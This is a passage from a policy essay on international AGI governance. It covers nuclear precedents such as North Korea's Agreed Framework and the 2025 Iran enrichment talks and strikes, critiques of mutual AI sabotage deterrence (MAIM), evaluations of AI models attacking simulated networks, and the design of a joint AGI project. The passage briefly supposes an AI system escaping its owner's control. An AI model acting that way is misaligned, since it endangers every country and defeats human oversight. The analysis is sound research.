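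The agreement ended over uranium enrichment, a different route to the bomb that the Agreed Framework restricted only indirectly, through a reference to an earlier declaration by the two Koreas. American officials said that North Korea admitted in October 2002 to having a secret enrichment programme. KEDO suspended oil deliveries from December, and North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended that notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

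KEDO cancelled the reactors in 2006. Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal* reports that it had never delivered critical nuclear components. Kerr's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* reports that South Korea agreed to pay for closing the project, and that the American and North Korean governments each accused the other of breaking the agreement. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

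In exchange for the oil, the United States and its partners got eight years without new plutonium from Yongbyon. That was a fair return, but it did not permanently change what North Korea wanted. Both sides could withdraw quickly, since KEDO could stop the oil shipments and North Korea had kept its reactor. This probably made the agreement easier to sign, but it also meant that little of it was left within two months of trust breaking down.

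### The enrichment consortium discussed with Iran

Diplomats had proposed joint enrichment with Iran long before 2025. Russia once suggested that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a venture in Russia. According to Bellona, an Iranian official named Saidi instead proposed that France form a consortium with Iran through Eurodif and the French nuclear company Areva, so that the French could monitor the work.

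A 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. By the end of May 2025, Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Reports differ on who revived the idea of a consortium that spring. According to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented a plan at the fourth round of talks, in Oman on 11 May, for a consortium of Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) cites an account that he had already raised the idea with the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, in the third round. American officials denied discussing a joint venture in Oman, and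 the Arms Control Association could not tell whether the two Gulf states would support one. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) credits Oman with the version that Washington adopted. Most likely Iran proposed a plant on its own territory, Oman helped turn the idea into something the Americans could consider, and Witkoff then offered a version that left the location open.

Oman's foreign minister delivered Witkoff's written offer on 31 May. Under the terms reported in Axios' *U.S. nuclear deal offer allows Iran to enrich uranium* (2025), Iran would build no new enrichment plants, stop developing new centrifuges and dismantle critical equipment for converting uranium. Enrichment would temporarily fall to 3%. Underground plants would stop operating for an agreed period, and those above ground could make only what reactors needed. Inspectors would get wider powers immediately,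 but sanctions relief would come only after Iran had satisfied the United States and the IAEA of its "real commitment".

*US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) describes an American offer to help Iran get nuclear power plants and to negotiate the construction of enrichment plants run by a regional consortium. Iran could keep enriching at low levels while the enrichment plants were being built, but would have to stop all enrichment at home once it began receiving any of the promised benefits. The offer did not specify which of the hundreds of American sanctions would end.

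Iran would therefore have made its largest concession early and received most of its benefits later. It also stood to lose the billions of dollars it had spent on its two main plants, and officials worried that their best scientists would emigrate while they waited for the consortium to take shape. A state that closed a frontier AI programme would have the same worry about its researchers.

The hardest question was where to put the plant. The Americans wanted it outside Iran, but a senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium based abroad was certain to fail. An Iranian lawmaker quoted in Naharnet's *Outline is emerging of US offer to Iran in high-stakes nuclear negotiations* understood the American plan to be a plant on a US-controlled island, with Iran able to hold a stake in the plant but not enrich uranium at home. Omani and Saudi officials had discussed using an island in the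 Persian Gulf, and Iranian negotiators planned to ask for an Iranian island, perhaps Kish or Qeshm.

Putting the enrichment plant on an island might have let both governments claim success, but it would not have settled who controlled the plant. Iran could have expelled its partners and kept the centrifuges if the plant was on Iranian territory, and the partners could have stopped the fuel if it was anywhere else. Forethought's draft has the same problem with control of datacenters, and it puts them all in founding countries.

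Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, attacked the American offer on 4 June. He argued that even a hundred power plants would be useless without enrichment, because Iran would depend on the United States for fuel. The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Imam Khameneis speech on the anniversary of Imam Khomeinis demise* (2025) shows that he based this partly on experience. Iran had agreed in Geneva in 2009 to send uranium abroad and get it back as fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, though Acton (2009), in *Geneva*, warned that technical problems could prevent the plan from working. In Khamenei's account, Iran later accepted an exchange mediated by two friendly countries but insisted that the fuel arrive first, and the other side broke its promise. American officials wanted Iran to deliver first, and they distrusted Iran because it had continued to enrich uranium while the two sides argued.

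Khamenei objected to depending on foreign fuel rather than to joint ownership itself. Shortly before the speech, two Iranian officials told Fassihi and colleagues that Iran was open to a consortium because it did not want the talks to fail. The talks might have produced a compromise, but the two governments disagreed sharply about whether Iran would eventually enrich any uranium at home.

### Strikes during the talks

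While the United States was offering Iran a consortium, Israel was threatening to destroy Iran's nuclear plants. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was preparing to strike quickly if the talks collapsed, and American officials feared that Israel might not wait for their approval. Iranian officials warned that Iran would leave the NPT and end inspections if it were attacked.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks was due. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, which Iran had just disclosed to them. American bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, including the underground plant at Fordo. Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, so they have still not established whether the strikes damaged the Isfahan plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Massoud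 (2026) reported in *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme* that, a year later, the inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power station.

Offers and attacks alternated again in 2026. On 21 February, Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026) reported that the administration would consider letting Iran keep "token" enrichment, and that Trump had also received plans for killing Khamenei. The United States and Israel attacked a week later. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran discussed releasing $20 billion of frozen Iranian money in return for Iran's enriched uranium, according to Axios' *U.S. considers $20 billion cash-for-uranium deal with Iran* (2026). Exchanging one payment for a stockpile that inspectors could weigh is much simpler than forming a consortium.

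Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June under which Iran would at least dilute its uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). They missed their August deadline for a final agreement. *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reports that Iran offered in September to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. China and Russia would have been guarantors under an October draft, according to i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026). But Iran's security chief has insisted that the uranium will stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

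In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The next day, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its most enriched uranium. Araghchi said in early December that Iran was still willing to talk but did not trust the United States, which would have to meet seven demands or take other steps to build confidence, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

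Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 without being bombed. Trump nonetheless defends the bombing as the only long-term answer, and a supporter could point out that Iran offered to give up its stockpile after the attacks. The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it is no longer known where the existing material is or what condition it is in. They also gave Iran a reason to doubt any later American offer, because attacks had twice closely followed proposals that seemed to leave room for a deal.

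### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who controlled delivery | How fast the state could resume | Force | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPT | Supplier governments | Depends on its plants and materials | Not part of the treaty's bargain | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Urenco | The three partners together | Quickly, since partners had the technology | None | Still operating; designs stolen |
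| Eurodif | France | Iran had no enrichment plant | None | Money returned, no fuel |
| Agreed Framework | The US, South Korea and Japan | Weeks to months | The US considered a strike before the deal | Plutonium freeze for eight years |
| Iran, 2025 | Unsettled, because the site was | Weeks to enrich enough for a bomb before the strikes | Israel threatened it, then Israel and the US used it | No agreement |

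A state's ability to resume nuclear work seems to have affected how others treated it. North Korea could restart a reactor, and it received oil for years. When Iran asked Eurodif for fuel, it could make no comparable threat. The same ability also made each state dangerous, and Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 60% was one reason its enemies wanted to attack. Five cases are far too few to separate these effects from the other differences between them.

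The timing of force may matter too. In 1994 the possibility of an American strike may have encouraged North Korea to bargain, and it could expect the danger to recede once it agreed to the freeze. In 2025 Iran was attacked while its negotiators were still preparing for another meeting. A government cannot offer safety in exchange for restraint if the other side expects to be attacked either way.

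### Why AI is a harder case

Inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and seal its containers. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy to look for. These checks work only if inspectors have access, as Isfahan shows. Model weights are much harder to account for, because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

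Stealing nuclear designs also leaves a thief with more work than stealing an AGI's weights would. Iran did not enrich uranium at Natanz until 2006, 19 years after it bought its first centrifuge designs, because it had to build the machines and make them work. Someone who stole an AGI's weights would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it. The disaster that followed the Khan theft took decades to unfold, but a comparable leak from an AGI project could matter within days.

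A supplier of reactor fuel can provide most of the civilian benefit of nuclear power without handing over a weapon. The division is less clear for AGI, because a system that can do any office job can also do AI research.

The largest difference between the nuclear and AGI cases may be how long a threat to resume work remains useful. North Korea tested a bomb 61 years after the United States did, and even a small arsenal made other countries treat it more cautiously. The threat to restart its frozen reactor was therefore as good a reason to keep sending oil in 1999 as in 1995. A threat to resume work on AGI might lose its force once a rival had a decisive advantage, and the rival would then have no need to keep sharing benefits.

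## How deterrence by sabotage is supposed to work

Deterrence by sabotage relies on states being able to damage each other's AI projects, which a state may still be able to do after giving up its own. In the best-known account, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will disable any AI project that seems likely to give one country power over all the others. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI. No state is publicly known to have disabled a rival's frontier AI project, so the debate rests mostly on reasoning and comparisons with other weapons.

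### The argument

A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, and might even neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia receiving such a promise from the United States. A system that escaped its owner's control could also endanger every country, including the owner's allies. Other states therefore have reason to stop a project to build superintelligence whether or not they expect its owner to stay in control.

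Rival states may also be able to sabotage a leading AI project. Frontier training takes place in large datacenters that are hard to hide, most AI companies have weak security, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a leading developer would rather spend on research.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state will probably sabotage a project that it fears threatens its survival, if it can both monitor and disable that project. If every government expects this, each will see an open bid for dominance as a waste of money and will not make one.

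The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state instead sabotages its rival's project before it is finished. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could retaliate reliably or identify who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, since a project that keeps breaking down is a poor investment whoever is causing it. They are right about the damage, but they also want sabotage to serve as a warning. A government that can't tell who damaged its project, or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault, learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

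### From spying to war

The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A state would start by spying on the project and might then sabotage it covertly. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on datacenters, and finally a wider conflict involving targets unrelated to AI. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), going step by step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker, who doesn't know what will work, try milder measures first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat alone might lead countries to police their own developers.

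The steps of escalation differ greatly in severity. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that states already hack each other routinely, whereas a missile strike on a rival's civilian datacenter would be far outside accepted behaviour. A state that had run out of quiet options would have to escalate sharply, and the project's owner might bet that the state would not do so.

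Hendrycks and colleagues think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone recommends, so they propose ways to make this less dangerous. Governments would discuss the escalation ladder in advance and say which developments would provoke them. They would build datacenters in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would let a worried state check a rumour before acting on it. Governments would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that nobody could disable them.

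Under the last proposal, a government would leave its most valuable technology open to attack, so that a rival could stop a project with a cyberattack and would not need missiles. According to Delaney, favouring MAIM means in practice not pursuing level five, the top of RAND's security scale. But a weakness that lets a rival disrupt a training run may also let it copy the model weights, and criminals may find the same weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that rogue actors could cause a catastrophe with capable AI, which is a reason for the strong security that MAIM discourages.

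### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing a red line, and the deterring side must be able to explain that line and monitor it. The deterring side must have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must exceed what the target hopes to gain, and the target must care about costs and benefits. MIRI considers the red line the main problem.

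Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line for sabotage at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Developers also approach that point gradually, because each model that is better at programming speeds up AI research a little more. For example, OpenAI's researchers came to use coding agents more and more, but there was no obvious month in which a rival should have intervened. A government that wanted to cross the line could advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

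This progress is even harder to observe from abroad, which is the central objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A model's abilities are hard to predict before training, and developers often improve them considerably afterwards. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese government could therefore have accurate intelligence on an American laboratory and still not see the danger.

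Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten something else that the rival values, but that would be close to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. For example, American generals have indicated, without specifying a threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

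The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. The generals left their response vague, but everyone would notice if the grid went down. With AI research, a rival might not know whether the forbidden act had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits, and reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term means too little to shape anyone's expectations.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Other states could detect either activity far more easily than they could judge a laboratory's research, but states would give up some of AI's benefits. This would enforce something like the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. It would deter states from developing advanced AI at all, while MAIM as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it would let development continue until just before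 the point that would provoke sabotage.

### Whether delay is enough

A state can deter a project by making it likely to fail (denial) or by threatening to hurt its owner in other ways (punishment). Denial is usually more stable, and MAIM relies on it at first. MIRI doubts that sabotage can stop a superpower's project for long, because developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, players acting as the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. MIRI concedes that this is a small sample.

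Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets American development back by at least six months. The best Chinese open model is only about three months behind, so a delay that long might put China ahead. The United States would then have trouble telling whether China wanted to stop the race or win it. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own work, which would make its motive clearer.

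A more basic difficulty is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its programme, because it loses the programme whether it stops or is sabotaged. Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), make this argument in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let V be what a state gains if its project succeeds, q the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K what the state loses in that case compared with having stopped voluntarily. Stopping is worth 0 and racing is worth (1 − q)V − qK, so the threat deters only if

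K > V(1 − q)/q

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Extra loss needed to deter |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | As much as the prize is worth |
| 80% | A quarter of the prize |
| 95% | About a twentieth of the prize |

If K is zero, racing is better whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. In practice K includes the money wasted on the project, but that is small compared with the power to dominate every other state. Attackers would therefore have to be almost certain of success or threaten much more than the project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without a formula, and warns that threats against other targets bring a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Cautious leaders might give up sooner than the formula implies, because they would dislike a large chance of failure even if the average result favoured racing. A benefit share would also reduce the loss needed to deter racing, because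 stopping would be worth more.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer methods than a recursion if it knew a recursion would provoke the strongest response. If it refused all inspections and kept going, other governments would have better evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would continue despite all this. But if one did, MAIM would have slowed the race and given more warning, which is a much smaller achievement than preventing bids for dominance.

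### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race. This is partly fair, since governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even if nobody had written about MAIM. But a theory that presents sabotage as normal could make governments more willing to use it.

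In December 2025, Delaney made rough personal estimates of the probability of each main step, using the example of an American lead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China carries out sabotage that delays the Americans by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

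Delaney describes this 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but the first two steps already include that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives way. On these estimates, there is about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, or about two such cases for every three in which sabotage works as intended. Not all of these would mean war, because the United States might carry on behind better defences.

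Two of the RAND critics have since worked on less confrontational strategies. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the United States to withstand whatever AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack, though resilience may not help much against a true superintelligence.

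### Cheaper attacks and better defences

Much of this debate dates from 2025, and AI has since become far better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

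| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain a useful test for much longer. But, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, AISI switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. On real software and hardware, tests show a large but less complete advance. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

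These results make sabotage look more feasible, but mostly at the lower steps of the ladder. They show that a model can break into a network, but they don't show that it can keep a superpower's AI project from recovering. The low price also matters less to China or the United States, which already employ skilled hackers, than to countries that don't. If open models stay six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, as Barry found, anyone could download the equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps.

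Criminals are already using available AI tools in cyber attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not risen in line with the record number of security fixes. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used tools including cheap open models against familiar weaknesses. As such attacks become common, an AI project's owner will find it harder to tell whether an attack is a rival's warning or ordinary crime.

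Defenders have the same AI tools. In a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC said that the developers of Linux, the operating system that much of the internet runs on, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely than defenders.

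A leading AI project may be an exception, since it can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws while its rivals are still attacking with weaker ones. If its lead grew during a recursion, this advantage might grow too. The threat of cyberattack would then be strongest early on, when few governments would think the danger justified an attack, and would weaken as their fear grew. Nobody has tested this, but it is a serious problem for a theory that depends on weaker states being able to stop a stronger one.

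The new attacks also make it harder to leave projects vulnerable on purpose. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection combined with a refusal to negotiate as a sign of hostile intent. But every AI company now has ordinary reasons to improve its security, so protection alone is weak evidence of such intent.

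Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone and become dangerously unstable. A state could try to escape even those threats by moving its computers underground or spreading training over many sites, both of which Delaney considers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that building such defences would take so long that a developer would lose its competitive position. That argument was strong while defence depended on scarce experts, but AI that can find and fix flaws cheaply weakens it, at least for software.

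### No government has declared this policy

No government has publicly said that it would sabotage a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Secret plans may therefore exist, but they would do little to deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

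MIRI asks why there has been no visible sabotage or threat of it, apart from export controls. Governments may not believe that superintelligence is near, or may expect to catch up by copying the leader. Either explanation would fit what American and Chinese officials have said and done in 2026.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The bombing of Iran in 2025 shows that a state will attack a facility it fears, but it is weaker evidence about how China and the United States would act towards each other, because each could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The aftermath also counts against the theory, because MAIM needs inspections to remain stable and Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites.

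Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how states will behave, not advocating attacks. But they also recommend ways to make mutual sabotage threats more stable, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would "clearly be warranted" against a fully automated research programme. A reader can accept the prediction without accepting the advice. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a long pause, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

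The measures that are supposed to prevent a disaster all depend on governments, which have hardly begun to take them. Washington and Beijing could use their planned channel on AI safety to discuss which projects would alarm them, but for now each would have to guess which ones the other would attack.

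## What threats of sabotage would do to a joint project

Hendrycks and colleagues, who devised MAIM, seem to hold opposite views of joint projects. They reject the "monopoly strategy", in which a single project tries to control advanced AI, and they list a "CERN for AI" as a variant of it. Yet in their conclusion they hope for a slow path to superintelligence under multilateral supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

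Both views can be right if they concern different projects. Members of a consortium of nine allies see it as shared control, but China or Russia would see it as a monopoly held by the nine. States that could attack a project have less reason to do so if they belong to it, or can at least inspect it and halt its work.

A joint project that starts in the middle of a race has to win it, and Forethought wants its project to be "decisively ahead" of the competition. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold off bids to win the race for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. A joint project would then come after rivals had learned to monitor and stop each other's work. In Delaney's summary of the theory, the safest path is similarly for the United States and China to raise their AI capabilities slowly and together while the threat of sabotage remains.

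### Threats that make a deal easier

Forethought lists threats of attack among the reasons for the US to share control of AGI. It adds that these threats might not have to be very credible, because the US would still keep most of the control.

In the two-state model without sabotage, racing is worth 0.18 to the laggard and 0.72 to the leader, so both gain from a joint project if the laggard's share is between 0.18 and 0.28. Suppose instead that sabotage would stop any race with probability 0.5, leaving both states with nothing, but that nobody would sabotage a joint project. Racing is then worth half as much to each state, so both gain if the laggard's share is between 0.09 and 0.64.

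Outsiders might sabotage the joint project too. If the probability that they stop it is r, the two states' combined expected payoff is only 1 − r. The states need at least 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 between them to prefer the deal to a race, so a deal is possible only if r is below 0.55.

| Chance that outsiders stop the joint project | Smallest share the laggard will accept | Largest share the leader will offer |
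| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9% | 64% |
| 25% | 12% | 52% |
| 50% | 18% | 28% |
| 55% | 20% | 20% |

If sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the joint project, the same as its chance of stopping a race, the terms return to what they were without sabotage. The threats then only halve what both states can expect. They help a deal only if a joint project is safer from attack than a national one.

Threats can also favour one side. If only the laggard can sabotage its rival, the laggard still needs 0.18 and the leader will still give up 0.64. If stopping the leader would also let the laggard win, racing is worth 0.54 to the laggard, so it would demand more than half the value of AGI. This could happen if the laggard were only a few months behind.

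Forethought's plan would not give control to the states that could threaten an attack. Founders such as Canada and the Netherlands would be very unlikely to bomb American datacenters. China and Russia might, but neither is a founder. The United States could satisfy its eight allies with 15% of the equity and still face the same threat from China and Russia.

### What an outsider would weigh

A state that attacks the project gives up its benefit share, so a larger share should make an attack less attractive. Let s be the share, h the chance that the project's members would use AGI to dominate the state, H what it would then lose, and a the chance that its attack would stop the project. If the members would not retaliate, attacking is better when

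a × h × H > s(1 − h)

The left side is the expected loss that the attack would prevent, and the right side is the share the state would otherwise have received. The table shows how likely a state must think domination is before an attack is worthwhile, assuming that an attack has a 50% chance of success and that the loss from domination equals the value of AGI. Under Forethought's formula, China would receive 0.87% of the profits.

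| Benefit share | No retaliation | Retaliation that costs a tenth of the value of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.87% | 1.7% | 21% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% |

Fear of retaliation would deter a worried government from sabotage much more than the payout in the draft, which would have little effect. The project could also try to reduce the government's fear of being dominated. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It finds that this would be very difficult if a rival is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage.

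Real governments, however, might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would reach it, or that it would want to use it against them. A government that put these chances at 50%, 50% and 20% would estimate a 5% risk of domination. According to the table, a 10% share would prevent an attack at that risk even without retaliation, but the share in the draft would not. Patell and Guest add that reassurance might only need to last until the rival caught up or gained some other advantage.

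They identify two reasons why promises of restraint are hard to believe. A penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AGI had made far richer, and a government that means its promise today might change its mind or lose an election. A coalition could reduce the risk from a change of government, because a new leader in one country could not redirect the project alone. But this works only if the voting rules require several founders to agree, and the rules in Forethought's draft treaty don't.

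Joint government ownership could also increase suspicion. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' views of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They would have even less reason to see a project owned by nine governments as purely commercial.

### The conflict in the good-standing rule

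Under Forethought's draft, a non-member is in good standing only if it has not "engaged in cyber attacks or other aggressive action" against members. A state that accepts the share therefore gives up sabotage, the threat of which may have been why members found the share worth offering.

A state that gives up the ability to sabotage the project loses its best means of securing its share of the benefits. Under Powell's formula, even owners who are sure to win any confrontation can credibly promise half the project's value to a state with a 50% chance of destroying the project, but nothing to a state that can't attack.

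The rule forbids attacks but not the ability to attack, so China could keep its missiles and hackers. But to know that it could disable a datacenter with a cyberattack, a state has to find a way into the network and keep finding new ones as engineers fix flaws, and members could call this an attack. Forethought hopes that benefits will discourage outsiders from espionage and brinkmanship as well as from racing, whereas under MAIM rivals rely on espionage to learn what a project is doing.

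Two gaps in the wording make the rule harder to accept. It sets no starting date, and states already hack each other routinely, so on a literal reading China and Russia might never qualify. It also binds only one side, because members promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty but promise nothing about attacks by ordinary means.

The project's own security adds to the problem. Forethought's draft requires models that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks". A network that secure would also be hard to sabotage quietly. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence by sabotage largely requires projects secure enough to keep models from non-state groups but open enough for other states to monitor and sabotage. If Forethought's project met its security target, states outside it would be left mainly with missile strikes as a means of sabotage,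 a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

### Inspections, suspended threats and off-switches

Outsiders would have less need to spy on the project if they had the right to station inspectors at its datacenters. The inspectors could check how large its training runs were and whether AI systems had taken over its research. This would address two of the doubts that Patell and Guest describe, since outsiders would know more about how close the project was to AGI and what its members meant to do with it. Forethought's draft gives non-members no such right. Inspectors who saw enough to judge a model might also learn enough to help copy it, and their warnings would help only states that could still act on them.

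A treaty could instead suspend the threat. Outsiders would keep the means to attack but promise not to use them while the project admitted inspectors, paid benefit shares on time and gave notice before it automated AI research. If the project broke those terms, a state could carry out a limited attack and remain in good standing. It would be hard to decide when a breach had happened. Under the draft, members decide by a two-thirds vote whether a state is in good standing, so the project would be judging a state that had accused it. An independent panel would be fairer, though the owners of AGI might ignore it.

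Shared off-switches would be safer than missiles because they can stop a project without killing anyone. Forethought would give them only to leaders of the founding countries. Giving each outsider its own switch would risk needless shutdowns. If nine states each had a 2% chance of using a switch without good reason in any year, and acted independently, the project would have a 17% chance of a needless shutdown each year and a 60% chance of at least one over five years. If a shutdown ended the project for good, the five-year risk would exceed the 55% limit at which a deal disappears in the two-state model.

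Requiring three of the nine to act together would cut the five-year risk to about 0.3%. The real risk would be higher, since the same rumour could frighten several governments at once. This still seems the best available design, provided that outsiders hold at least three switches and so can act without a founder's help. Outsiders would also want to keep a suspended threat of sabotage, because the host country could disconnect the switches.

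### Four possible memberships

Who would want to attack a joint project depends mostly on who belongs to it.

| Members | Who still has a motive to attack | Whom the project threatens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States and its allies | China and Russia | China and Russia first, then other outsiders |
| The United States and China | Russia, and perhaps other nuclear powers | Nearly every other state |
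| Middle powers alone | The United States or China, if the project catches up | Nobody at first |
| Nearly every state | A few outsiders and discontented members | Its own members, if a few of them take it over |

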